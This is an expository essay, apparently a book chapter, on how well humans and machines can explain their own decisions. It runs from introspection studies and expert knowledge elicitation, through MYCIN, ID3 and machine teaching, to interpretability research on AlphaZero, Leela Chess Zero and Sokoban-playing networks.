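In *Unconscious influences on decision making*, Newell and Shanks (2014) reviewed several lines of research and found little convincing evidence that factors outside awareness affect people's decisions. They proposed that, to test awareness fairly, researchers should ask about information relevant to the decision, ask during it or very soon afterwards, give people good cues for remembering, and prevent irrelevant pressures, such as a wish to look sensible, from distorting the answers.

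Newell and Shanks thought the stocking experiment failed on relevance, an argument Smith and Miller first made in 1978. Shoppers usually examine items one at a time from left to right. If they prefer each new pair as long as it seems no worse than the one before, they will always choose the pair on the far right when all four are identical. A shopper who follows this rule is deciding on quality and is right to deny that position matters, because position affects only the order in which the shopper sees the stockings. They compared this to a person who views apartments from Monday to Thursday and takes the last one. It would be odd to say that the day of the week had unconsciously influenced the choice.

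This seems right about position, but it does not fully justify the shoppers' answers. The pairs were identical, so no difference in quality can explain why the shoppers chose one over another. The way they treated ties decided the choice, and apparently nobody mentioned that. The interviewers did not ask about it either, so the experiment cannot show whether the shoppers could have described their rule for ties.

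Sher and Winkielman (2014) agreed with Newell and Shanks that evidence for unconscious influence is only as good as the measure of awareness, but thought the two had understated that evidence. They also thought that, given how the mind is organised, people probably cannot report some of what guides their behaviour.

### How well people know their own priorities

Some decisions allow a more exact test. A person choosing a home might care a great deal about size and a little about the kitchen. Researchers can estimate these weights by having the person choose among many homes and calculating which weights best reproduce the choices. They can then ask the person how much each feature mattered and compare the answers with the calculated weights.

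Early results were discouraging. In a 1972 study that Newell and Shanks discuss, the weights that 13 stockbrokers said they gave to different factors had a correlation of only 0.34 with the weights calculated from their decisions. People in such studies tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate that of major ones. Newell and Shanks suspect that the methods partly explain these results. People stated their weights in a single rating at the end, often after hundreds of decisions. A doctor might also use a patient's body weight and blood pressure interchangeably, because they usually go together. If a study uses made-up cases where they don't, the calculation will give each a moderate weight, while the doctor truthfully calls both important.

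People do better when they only have to recognise their own approach. Harries and colleagues asked doctors whether they would prescribe a drug to each of 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, they showed each doctor 12 bar charts of calculated weights, including the doctor's own, and asked the doctor to pick the three that best matched their own weights. The doctors' picks included their own chart 48% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

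*Parental rights or parental wrongs*, a study of how parents choose schools, reports that correlations between the weights people state and those calculated from their choices typically fall between 0.40 and 0.70. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) had participants make 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features in a table, and then report how much each feature had mattered. Within-person correlations were higher than the typical range for homes, averaging 0.80 and 0.86 in two experiments, but averaged 0.57 for films.

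Part of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half of the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature and only needed to name it. Without them, the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82. Morris and colleagues also asked people whether they had used any of three shortcuts, such as giving equal weight to every feature they cared about. Between 35% and 47% described their method entirely correctly, compared with the 17% expected from guessing. When 147 decision scientists predicted the results for homes, they expected a correlation of only 0.44 for the weights. But their average prediction for the shortcuts, 36%, was almost exactly right.

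Morris and colleagues then ran a more demanding version of Nisbett and Wilson's comparison between participants and observers. Each observer saw all of one participant's choices and earned a bonus for working out that person's weights. The participants had no such bonus but were still more accurate, with an average correlation 0.17 higher for homes and 0.25 higher for films. This contradicts the prediction that observers should do as well. Researchers have since given language models a similar test.

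Participants could have drawn on memories or beliefs about themselves that the observers lacked, so the result is not conclusive evidence of introspection. Morris and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate. Accuracy ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and people who rated themselves as more introspective did no better.

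The two sets of results conflict less than they appear to. Morris and colleagues put every relevant feature in a table and told people at the start to pay attention to how they were choosing. Nisbett and Wilson had said that people would report correctly when the real causes were noticeable and plausible, and the size of a home is both. They had looked for errors where nobody would suspect the cause. Morris and colleagues did not test such causes, but they suggest adding subtle visual cues that change how people choose and asking whether people can tell what changed.

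### When skill leaves little to report

If people can report only what they attend to, practice should make them worse at reporting how they perform a skill. A beginner at golf has to think about grip, stance and swing, while an expert can putt without attending to any of them.

In 2001 the psychologists Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr asked novice and expert golfers how to putt in general and what they remembered of particular putts. The experts remembered less about those putts than the novices did. In *Expertise, attention, and memory in sensorimotor skill execution*, published the following year, Beilock, Wierenga and Carr had golfers putt while listening for certain words. Listening did not make experienced golfers less accurate, and they later recognised more of the words than novices did, which suggests that putting had left them attention to spare. They again remembered less about their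 putts than novices did.

General knowledge of a skill can survive without memories of using it. In *Amnesia Observed*, Schacter (1983) describes an extreme case, a man with severe memory loss whom he accompanied on two rounds of golf. The man knew a great deal about the game but could not remember his strokes on a hole or find the balls he had just driven. An expert with a normal memory may also explain a particular putt from general knowledge of how to putt, as Nisbett and Wilson's partygoer drew on general knowledge of parties.

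Experts can perform worse when they pay close attention to what they are doing. Beilock, Carr and colleagues (2002) had football players dribble a ball through a slalom course while either concentrating on their technique or doing a second task. Experienced players dribbled better with their right foot when doing the second task, but better with their weaker left foot when concentrating on technique. Novices dribbled better with either foot when concentrating. An expert who watches each step closely enough to report it may therefore no longer be performing in the usual way.

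Describing a skill afterwards may also harm it. In 2008 Kristin Flegal and Michael Anderson asked 80 golfers to practise a putt until they had holed it three times in a row. Half then spent five minutes describing what they had done, while the others did an unrelated verbal task. When they tried the putt again, the more skilled golfers who had described it needed far more attempts to reach the same standard than the more skilled golfers who had not. Live Science's *Golf Tip*, citing a newspaper, reports that they needed about twice as many. Describing the putt had no such effect on the less skilled golfers. In The University Record's *Overthinking and motor skills*, Flegal attributes the harm to a mismatch between memories that people can put into words and the nonverbal memories behind a skill.

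One experiment with 80 golfers is not enough to establish this finding, particularly as even the better group played at an intermediate level. Flegal mentioned similar results from researchers in Italy studying gymnastics. Some other findings about golf putting have failed to replicate. *Expecting to teach a novel golf putting task did not enhance retention* reports a failure to confirm that people learn a putt better if they expect to teach it, and FORRT's *Enhanced expectancies facilitate golf putting* records a failed replication of another putting effect in 2025. Neither replication tested Flegal and Anderson's claim, but the failures are a reason for caution about small experiments in this field.

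Psychologists also disagree about how automatic expert performance is. In *Cognitive Mediation of Putting*, Arsal, Eccles and Ericsson contrast the view that skill reduces the role of thinking with the view that experts think more about what they are doing. They had golfers think aloud as they putted. If the second view is right, experts have more to report than Beilock and Carr's results suggest, provided someone asks at the right moment. Engineers who tried to turn experts' knowledge into computer programs mostly had to rely on interviews, which leave out much of what an expert no longer notices.

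## Expert systems and rules learned from examples, 1960s to 1990s

One of the best-known of these programs was MYCIN, which Edward Shortliffe and colleagues at Stanford University developed in the 1970s to advise doctors on antibiotics for serious infections. MYCIN was an expert system, a program that applies rules representing what human experts know. In *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, the British AI researcher Donald Michie (1985) made explanation part of the definition. He held that a program that gives good advice without reasons an expert can relate to may be valuable software but is not an expert system.

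MYCIN had several hundred rules. One was that if an organism is rod-shaped, Gram-negative (the result of a standard laboratory stain) and able to grow without oxygen, there is evidence of strength 0.6 that it is a Bacteroides. The program worked backwards from its goal. To identify an organism, it collected the rules that could settle the identity and checked their conditions, using further rules where it had any and asking the doctor where it did not.

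A doctor who did not understand why the program had asked a question could type WHY, and the program would display the rule it was trying to apply. Typing WHY again displayed the rule that needed this rule's conclusion, and so on up to the overall goal. Another command, HOW, displayed the rules behind a conclusion the program had already reached.

These explanations were faithful by construction because MYCIN displayed the same rules it ran on. If a programmer deleted a rule, both the advice that depended on it and the explanation would change. But the explanations described how the program reached its advice, and a doctor might reach the same advice differently. Scott, Clancey and colleagues point out in *Methods for Generating Explanations* that such a system need not imitate human reasoning.

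They also left out much of the medicine. One rule was not to give tetracycline to a child under eight. A doctor who typed WHY would see the rule but not the reason for it, which is that the drug builds up in growing bones and teeth and can permanently discolour the teeth. MYCIN could give correct advice without this fact, so nobody had put it in. But a doctor who knows the reason can judge when to break the rule, for instance when a child's life is in danger and no other drug will work.

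William Clancey, a member of the Stanford group, noticed such gaps when he tried to teach medical students from MYCIN's rules. One rule about meningitis in alcoholics applied only to patients over 17. The age limit was there to stop the program from asking whether a small child was an alcoholic, but nothing in the rule distinguished it from the medical conditions. Clancey argued in *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1981) that the rules were condensed from models of disease and that only those models could justify them. He had once labelled a printout of the rules "What Mycin Knows", but by 1993 he preferred "Our representations of what Drs. Shortliffe, Blum, and Yu know."

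### What experts leave out

Getting the rules was slow. A programmer, called a knowledge engineer, interviewed an expert, turned the answers into rules, and went back to the expert when the program made mistakes. In 1977 Edward Feigenbaum, who helped found the field at Stanford, called this "the bottleneck problem of applied artificial intelligence". Nearly ten years after the first laboratory demonstrations, Michie thought that at most ten expert systems were earning money. His laboratory in Edinburgh had tested whether experts can state a smaller share of what they do as the skill becomes more complex. He called the results conclusive but gave no figures.

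Researchers measured how much experts could explain of their own work using cognitive task analysis, a group of methods for finding out what experts notice and decide during a task. In 1994 C.-J. Chao and Gavriel Salvendy recorded six expert programmers tracking down faults, then asked them to explain what they had done. No programmer could account for more than 41% of their diagnostic actions, 53% of their debugging actions or 29% of their interpretations. Together, the six accounts covered 87%, 88% and 62%, so the programmers had left out different things.

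In 2014 Maura Sullivan and colleagues published a study of three surgeons teaching an emergency operation to open an airway through the neck. They compared the lessons with a list of steps compiled from detailed interviews with surgeons. On average, the lessons left out 51% of the actions and 73% of the decisions. In interviews, the three teachers described 44% of all the steps unprompted and 66% after further questions. Researchers often say that experts omit about 70% of what they know, but that estimate rests on small studies like this one. The true share omitted could be higher, because a step that no surgeon reported would not be on the list.

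Interviewers learn more by asking about particular cases, as Ericsson and Simon's theory of verbal reports would predict. In the critical decision method, which Gary Klein and colleagues developed in work with firefighters, an expert recounts one difficult incident. The interviewer then goes back through the incident and asks, for each decision, what the expert noticed, what else they considered and what a novice might have done wrong. Other researchers interview several experts separately and then ask them to correct each other's accounts.

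### Decision trees for chess endings

Michie noted that experts teach apprentices mostly through carefully ordered examples and state few rules. A program that learned from examples could therefore bypass the bottleneck. The psychologist Earl Hunt had published a method for this in 1966. Ross Quinlan, who had once assisted Hunt, was a visiting professor at Stanford in 1978 when he extended the method to solve an exercise Michie had set for a class there. He called his program ID3.

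The exercise was about chess endings with a king and rook against a king and knight. The program had to recognise positions in which the rook's side could capture the knight or give checkmate on its next move, whatever the knight's side did. ID3 starts from a list of positions, each labelled lost or safe and described by the answers to a fixed set of questions. It produces a decision tree, in which each answer leads to another question or to a verdict of lost or safe.

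Suppose the rook attacks Black's knight in eight positions with Black to move. Three are lost and five are safe. ID3 first chooses the question that leaves the least uncertainty about the verdict. If a share p of a group is lost, the group's uncertainty is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p). This is 1 for an even split and 0 if every position has the same verdict. For the eight positions, it is 0.95. The last column of the table gives the average uncertainty of the "yes" and "no" groups, weighted by their size.

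| Question | Yes: lost, safe | No: lost, safe | Uncertainty left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Black's king in check? | 3, 1 | 0, 4 | 0.41 |
| Does Black's king guard the knight? | 0, 3 | 3, 2 | 0.61 |
| Is the knight on the edge of the board? | 2, 3 | 1, 2 | 0.95 |

ID3 tests for check first. All four positions without a check are safe, so that branch is finished. For the four with a check, it repeats the calculation and next tests whether the king guards the knight, which separates the safe position from the three lost ones. In the finished tree, Black is lost if the king is in check and does not guard the knight, and safe otherwise. The question about the edge of the board is unnecessary.

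Real positions have exceptions, since a king in check can sometimes step next to its knight and guard it. Quinlan also tried a harder version of the exercise, in which the rook's side moves first and chess masters can take up to half a minute per position. He devised 49 questions to describe the positions, and ID3 built a tree with 177 nodes from 715 examples in 34 seconds, not counting the time he spent on the questions. The tree ran five times as fast as the best program Quinlan could write by hand, which had taken him months and was no more accurate.

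Anyone could follow the tree's questions to a verdict, so it fully stated a strategy for classifying these positions. But a chess master who looked at it could not make sense of any part of it. ID3 chooses questions only by how well they separate the examples, so the groups it forms need not match any patterns that masters recognise. Michie's group had the same experience with other chess endings, as did its industrial partners with fault-finding in circuit boards. Michie worried about what would happen if engineers used such programs to control nuclear power stations.

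Alen Shapiro, a doctoral student in Edinburgh, solved the problem with a method called structured induction. An expert first divides the task into named subproblems, then divides those until each depends on only a few questions. The expert then gives examples for each subproblem, and ID3 builds a small tree from them. The program can explain a verdict as a short chain of named reasons. WILLARD, a thunderstorm forecasting system with a similar hierarchy, had 30 small rules learned from about 140 examples.

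The names and the hierarchy made the trees readable, but both came from the expert, so part of the bottleneck remained. By 1988 Stephen Muggleton had written programs that proposed intermediate concepts themselves. In *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988) hoped that these programs would make it possible to tackle problems for which no human expert had useful concepts.

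### Rules better than the expert's

In the 1970s, researchers at the University of Illinois compared two ways of producing rules for diagnosing 19 soybean diseases: interviewing an expert and having a program learn from examples. The rules they wrote with the plant pathologist Barry Jacobsen correctly diagnosed 83% of 376 new cases. The program learned its rules from 307 plants, each described by 35 observations, and these rules were more than 99% accurate. Jacobsen improved his rules until they reached 93%, then gave up and adopted the program's rules for his own work.

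Michie (1986), in *The Superarticulacy Phenomenon in the Context of Software Manufacture*, argued that a machine can state a skill that the people who have it cannot. The soybean experiment supports a slightly different claim, because the program learned from confirmed diagnoses. Its rules therefore describe the diseases and may have little to do with how Jacobsen recognised them. The program also relied on people to decide which observations mattered, which Michie thought experts did well even when they could not state whole rules.

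A program that learns from an expert's decisions comes closer to describing the expert's skill. EARL, which diagnosed faults in large electrical transformers, agreed with the expert it was based on in all 30 test cases. Even this complete agreement does not show that EARL and the expert reached their diagnoses in the same way.

### Testing whether a machine can teach

In 1988 Michie set out three criteria for machine learning. A program meets the weak criterion if its predictions improve as it gets more data. To meet the strong criterion, it must also state what it has learned in explicit symbols. The ultra-strong criterion requires it to teach people what it has learned, so that they perform better than people who study the data alone. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) proposes meeting the ultra-strong criterion as a central goal for AI systems that do research.

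Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, reported the first test of the ultra-strong criterion. They disguised the relation between grandparent and grandchild as a rule about fictitious chemical reactions. A program learned the rule from examples, but only one of 22 students who saw the same examples could state it. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after reading the program's rule. Practice alone is unlikely to explain the improvement, because a second group who got the rule without first trying to find it scored 4.33, which was not significantly lower. All the students already knew the programming language the rule was written in.

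An explanation can also make people worse at a task. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands, after trials with the ordinary game had shown no consistent effect. A program learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. Its rule for winning in two was to create two threats at once while leaving the opponent with none. In the main comparison, 58 people recruited online received training examples, and half of them also received explanations of the program's rules.

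The explanations helped people find two-move wins but made no difference to one-move wins. For three-move wins, people who received explanations got worse and ended up below those who had learned without them. Ai and colleagues propose that an explanation helps only if it is simple enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. One-move wins are easy to find without an explanation, while the rule for three-move wins had seven parts. When describing their own strategies for these positions, people recruited online seldom got beyond two of the parts, and a small group of students seldom got beyond four. Remembering only part of a rule may be worse than having no rule. But the researchers estimated these limits from the same experiment, so the harm does not independently confirm their theory.

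The students' descriptions also show that people can be much better at a task than at describing how they do it. About 70% of the three-move choices they had to explain were correct, but none of their descriptions met the researchers' standard for a good one.

The order of teaching matters too. In *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2022) taught people with no programming background an efficient way to sort objects. They did better if they first learned to merge two sorted groups, and explanations from a program helped them improve their methods further.

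In these experiments, researchers had done much of the work of turning the programs' rules into teaching material. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025), in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, gave this job to language models. The explanations taught people to find a faulty part in a circuit by choosing the test that comes closest to halving the number of suspects. Three language models, two of which had written some of the explanations, rated them above the kind of hand-made templates used in earlier studies. But among 144 people, those who read the models' explanations did no better than those who studied alone, so the high ratings did not predict learning. Short explanations written by experts helped people who had started well, though this finding came from an exploratory analysis. The language models dated from early 2025 or before, and newer ones may write better lessons.

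### Perfect play with no stated strategy

Complete databases of chess endings, such as the seven-piece table described earlier, are the extreme case of skill without explanation. To make one, a program first marks every position in which one side has already lost. It then marks the positions from which the opponent can reach a lost position in one move, and the positions in which every move by the losing side leads to one of those. It repeats these two steps until it finds no new positions to mark.

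In 1983 Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built such a database for two bishops against a knight. Chess players had long believed that the defender could usually draw. The database showed that the bishops generally win if the players ignore the fifty-move rule, though this can take 66 moves. John Roycroft, whom Michie and Hayes-Michie call the world's foremost scholar of endings, studied this one with the database's help. When Michie's group later tested him, he had mastered part of the ending but not all of it. Roycroft could look up the best move in any position but still failed to find a usable description of the whole ending, though one person's failure does not prove that none exists.

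The group then studied the ending of two bishops against a queen, which has about a hundred million positions. They sent 13 grandmasters one of the longest winning lines and asked them to divide it into phases. Only three replied, and all three asked the researchers not to make their comments public. Michie and Hayes-Michie thought the problem's complexity had overawed the grandmasters, though some may have been too busy to reply.

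At the Linares tournament in 1992, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game that could lead to an ending with two bishops against a knight. Timman prepared with published computer analysis of that ending and won, as *A Database as a Second* recounts. His task was easier than Roycroft's, because he needed to prepare only for positions that could arise from that game.

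## Self-taught game players and what their networks compute, 1992 to 2026

In 1992 Gerald Tesauro of IBM produced TD-Gammon, a strong backgammon program. It used a small neural network to estimate each side's chances in a position, rather than readable rules like MYCIN's or the plain questions in the trees that baffled chess masters. After every roll of the dice, the program evaluated the position each legal move led to and played the move with the best estimate. The network began with random weights and learned by playing against itself. After each move, training shifted the previous estimate towards the new one, and at the end of the game it shifted the last estimate towards the result. After 1.5 million training games, a later version lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point.

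TD-Gammon changed how people play an opening roll of 4 and 1. Experts had usually played the 1 by putting a lone piece on a valuable point near home, where the opponent might hit it. TD-Gammon rated splitting the two rearmost pieces slightly higher. Experts tried the split, played out the resulting positions many times, and mostly switched. The program gave only a number, so experts had to work out the justification themselves.

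In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. On move 37 of the second game, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would hardly have considered playing. One of its networks, trained on human games, put the chance of a person choosing that move at about one in 10,000. Some commentators thought the move was a mistake but later came to admire it, and AlphaGo won. The network's estimate shows how unusual the move was, but not what was good about it. AlphaGo had started by imitating people, but its successor AlphaZero learned from self-play alone.

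### How an AlphaZero-type program picks a move

AlphaZero combines a network with a tree search. As in the Nim program built on its design, the network gives each legal move a probability and the position a value, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The search then explores lines of play one at a time. In each position it passes through, it follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

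score = Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value of the lines that have gone through the move, and P is the probability the network gave the move. The search has tried this move n times and all the moves in the position a total of N times. The constant c sets how much weight the network's suggestions get. The second half of the formula is a bonus for moves that the network rates as likely but the search has rarely tried.

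If the search has made 100 visits to a position and c is 1.5, the bonus for each move is 15 × P / (1 + n).

| Move | P | Visits (n) | Average value (Q) | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 74 | 0.20 | 0.120 | 0.320 |
| B | 0.36 | 19 | 0.02 | 0.270 | 0.290 |
| C | 0.04 | 7 | 0.30 | 0.075 | 0.375 |

The search follows C, which the network gave a low probability but which has led to good positions so far. It picks the opponent's reply by the same formula, from the opponent's side, and continues until it reaches a new position, which the network evaluates. If the value is −0.50 for the player choosing between A, B and C, the average for C falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and its score to 0.267, so the next line will go through A. During training, AlphaZero explored 800 lines like this for each move. When the search ends, the program normally plays the move with the most visits, and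 training adjusts the network's probabilities towards the visit counts.

AlphaZero can print every line it examined, with the visits and average value of each move, and this record is as faithful as Deep Blue's log. It would show, for instance, that the search dropped C because of one particular reply, but not why the network gave C a probability of 4% or valued the last position at −0.50. Both numbers come from a network with millions of weights that nobody chose, whereas Deep Blue's programmers wrote its scoring rules.

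### Looking for human concepts in AlphaZero

In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik, asked whether the network's activations contain anything a chess player would recognise. They used probes, which are small models trained to extract one piece of information from a network's activations.

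The researchers began with concepts that an ordinary program can calculate from the board. Some were simple, such as whether a player still has both bishops, while others, including king safety, mobility and threats, came from the scoring rules of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program. They ran about 100,000 positions from human games through the network and recorded the 16,384 activations at the end of one layer. They then fitted a probe, a weighted sum of these activations that came as close as possible to the concept's value, and tested it on new positions. A penalty kept most of the weights at zero, which made it harder for the probe to compute the concept itself. For comparison, they fitted probes to the bare board and to random numbers.

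They repeated this for every layer and for versions of the network saved during training. Many concepts became easier to read after about 32,000 of the million training steps, around the time the network's choice of opening moves also changed quickly. From 64,000 steps, a probe ten layers into the network accounted for more than 75% of the variation in Stockfish's overall score. The network's value estimate depended mainly on the number and type of pieces early in training, with king safety and mobility becoming important later. A second training run gave very similar results. AlphaZero had never seen a human game, so it had not copied these concepts from people.

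Probes failed for some concepts, especially ones involving pawns. These failures are hard to interpret, because the network may lack the concept, store it in a form that a weighted sum cannot recover, or weigh its parts differently from Stockfish. In all 12 positions where the probe most overestimated Stockfish's score for White, White could take Black's queen, often in the middle of a queen exchange, which Stockfish leaves to its search.

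A successful probe is also limited evidence that a network uses a concept. McGrath and colleagues point out that the probe may be detecting something that merely tends to accompany the concept. Even if the network does encode the concept, it may not use it. For example, a network that plays Nim could encode the total number of objects in its activations, and a probe would find it, although the winning rule depends only on whether each column of the heap sizes, written in binary, has an odd or even number of 1s.

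To find out whether a network uses a concept, researchers have to change something and observe the effect, which is difficult in chess. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, removing the queen also puts the king in check. Changing the network's activations directly avoids this problem but may put the network into a state that no real position would produce, making its later calculations meaningless.

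### Evidence of look-ahead

One probe in that study could detect whether the opponent was threatening immediate checkmate, which suggested that the network looks at least one move ahead before any search begins. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) tested this idea by intervening on the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open program modeled on AlphaZero, with its tree search switched off. The network alone is rated above 2600 on the chess site Lichess.

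They chose puzzles that this network solves but a smaller version does not, which left about 22,500 out of 900,000. In one of them, White moves a knight to g6, Black must take it with a pawn, and White gives checkmate on the third move, counting both sides' moves, by moving a rook to h4. If the network looks ahead, what it computes about h4 should affect whether it moves the knight to g6.

Leela's network suits this test because it keeps a separate set of activations for each of the 64 squares. Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a network into another. They made a small change to the position, such as adding or removing a piece, that altered the stronger network's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker one's. They ran Leela's network on both versions, then ran it again on the original, replacing one square's activations in one layer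 with those from the altered version. If the correct move became much less likely, the replaced activations had held information the network needed to choose it.

The square that the researchers had altered mattered most in the early layers, and the square of the first move mattered most in the last layers. In between, the landing square of the third move became unusually important. Patching it in the tenth layer lowered the log-odds of the correct move by 1.88 on average. (The log-odds of a probability p is the natural logarithm of p / (1 − p), and a fall of this size takes a move's probability from 50% to 13%.) Patching the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log-odds by only 0.55 on average.

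The network has to move information from h4 to g6. Networks of this type, called transformers, pass information between squares through components called attention heads. For every pair of squares, a head calculates a weight that sets how much passes from one to the other. Among Leela's 360 heads, one in the twelfth layer stood out for often passing information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first. The researchers ablated this connection by setting its weight to zero. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log-odds of the correct move by over 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 weights to zero all at once had a much smaller effect.

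Other heads connect squares a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In puzzles that continued beyond the third move, the researchers stopped these heads from passing on information about what the piece could do from its new square. The log-odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. The researchers also trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square from the activations. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a copy of the network with random weights.

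Together these experiments are much better evidence than a probe alone, because the interventions show that the network uses the information. They do not show how it works out the later moves, or that it looks ahead in ordinary positions, since the puzzles were unusually hard and had many sacrifices. The effects were also weaker in puzzles where the opponent did not reply on the square the first piece had moved to. Jenner and colleagues followed only the best line and did not test whether the network compares alternatives. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that it considers several lines and processes information about positions up to seven moves ahead. How far it looks ahead varies greatly with the position.

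Stored patterns, rather than a general method of looking ahead, could also explain the results. A chess master who recognises a familiar mating pattern knows the final rook move without working it out. A network that had stored a great many patterns, each spanning several moves, would likewise represent the rook's landing square, and damaging that representation would spoil its choice of move. Positions unlike any in the training games would be a better test, because a general method should still work there and stored patterns should not.

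### Correct moves that the last layers override

A network that looks ahead can still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) fed the activations after each layer of the same Leela network directly into its final move-choosing stage, to find the move the network would play if it stopped at that layer.

In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, the ninth layer favoured checks, and a later layer favoured a quiet rook move. The network chose the correct move, a knight sacrifice, only in its final output. In a tournament between the layers, playing strength climbed from a rating of 351 for the bare input to about 1,000 after a few layers, levelled off, and then rose steeply to 2268 for the full network.

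The researchers also found what they call forgotten puzzles, in which a middle layer ranked the right move first but the final output did not. Using Jenner and colleagues' criteria for difficult positions, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved. Nearly half of the forgotten puzzles end in checkmate. In 87.3% the solution involves a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network replaced the solution with a quiet move.

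They repeated the look-ahead experiments on these puzzles and got similar patterns. The third move's landing square mattered, the same attention head passed information back from it, and a probe could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles. When the researchers compared the network's value output for the positions after the correct move and after its own choice, the correct move scored higher in 97.0% of the puzzles, so the network's two outputs usually favoured different moves.

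Sandmann and colleagues attribute the override to a learned preference for safety. They calculated how each layer's favoured moves would change Stockfish's measures of king safety and threats. Early and middle layers tended to favour attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favoured moves that protected the network's own king and reduced the opponent's threats. They tested whether this preference caused the errors by steering the network, which means adding a chosen direction to its activations. Steering it just before the last layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats recovered 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

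This is good evidence that the late preference for safety contributes to the errors, since steering in random directions did far worse. But with the same steering, the network also solved 34.4% of a set of puzzles that no layer had solved. Puzzles reward aggressive moves, so any steering towards attack should help, whether or not the network had already found the answer. On a general collection of 10,000 puzzles, the steered network solved 519 more but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

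The training objective does not explain the override, because training on the forgotten puzzles would have taught the network to play the correct move. When the researchers ran Leela's training search on these puzzles, an average of 93.1% of its visits went to that move. They suggest that caution works well in ordinary games and that the network also applies it in rare positions where it is wrong. The tree search usually corrects the error, but it takes longer than it would if it used the move preferences from one layer earlier.

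Predicting Leela's moves from an accurate description of its look-ahead would thus have given the wrong move in thousands of positions. A faithful explanation of Leela's move in any of these positions would need to include both the calculation that found the mate and the preference that outweighed it.

### Tracing one decision through the network

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, tried to follow a decision through the whole of a newer Leela network. A single unit in the network often responds to several unrelated things, so they used a technique developed for language models to build a substitute for each layer from thousands of components called features, only a few of which are active on any square. Three chess players rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to one kind of situation.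 The two types of features scored 4.15 and 3.73, while the network's own units scored 2.05.

The researchers named some features and tested the names with simple rules. One feature seemed to mark squares that the player's own knight can reach. It was active only on such squares, but on just 61% of them. When a feature they named "queen-exchange" was active, its rule held 74.6% of the time, and the feature was active in about half of the cases that fit the rule.

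In their main example, White can checkmate at once by taking the pawn on h7 with the queen. The network gave this move a probability of 28.8%, less than the 35.8% it gave to a pawn capture. To find out why, Lin and colleagues suppressed or copied individual features and recorded what changed. One feature marks squares that an enemy rook defends. When they copied its activation onto h7, as though a rook defended the pawn there, the probability of the mating move fell to 9.3%. This fits their interpretation of the feature, because the move would no longer be mate if a rook defended h7.

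They also found that White's pawn on g2, which has no obvious connection with the mate, made the network less likely to choose the mating move. Removing the pawn raised that move's probability to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn on the board but suppressing the feature that detects it had almost the same effect. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network was giving too much weight to defence. The experiment establishes that the pawn matters, but their explanation of how it matters is less certain. They believe the pawn feature works partly through the feature for queen exchanges, but changing the queen-exchange feature directly raised the probability of the mating move by less than four percentage points.

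They then compared the features behind the network's top two moves in many positions. The 100 features that most influenced one move had, on average, only 7% in common with the 100 that most influenced the other. This fell to 1.6% in positions where the network strongly preferred one move. The network appears to evaluate each move largely separately and compare them near the end.

### Planning in a box-pushing puzzle

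The clearest example of a describable method comes from Sokoban, a simpler game in which the player walks around a small maze and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push against a wall can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, researchers at DeepMind trained a network on this game using only rewards for good play. It has no tree search and no built-in model of what happens when a box moves. Several groups have since trained networks with the same design. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) singles out this design as a good case for studying planning because it can use extra thinking time. If the network processes the first position ten times before moving, it solves 4.7% more puzzles.

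That could happen without planning, so Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, required a planner to form sequences of future actions, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and be influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the network would later push a box off it and in which direction. The probes predicted this far better from the network's activations than from the board alone. When the researchers drew the predictions on the board, they formed paths from boxes to targets. These paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets at the same time, and the network rerouted some of them when the way was blocked. The researchers could also make the network form and carry out a different plan by altering its activations.

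Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, studied how a network's weights produce its plans. Their network has 96 channels, each holding one activation for every square. They found that 59 of them store paths. For example, a high activation in one channel means that a box on that square will go right. When the researchers erased what these 59 channels had carried over from the previous step, the share of puzzles solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 lowered it by 10.5%.

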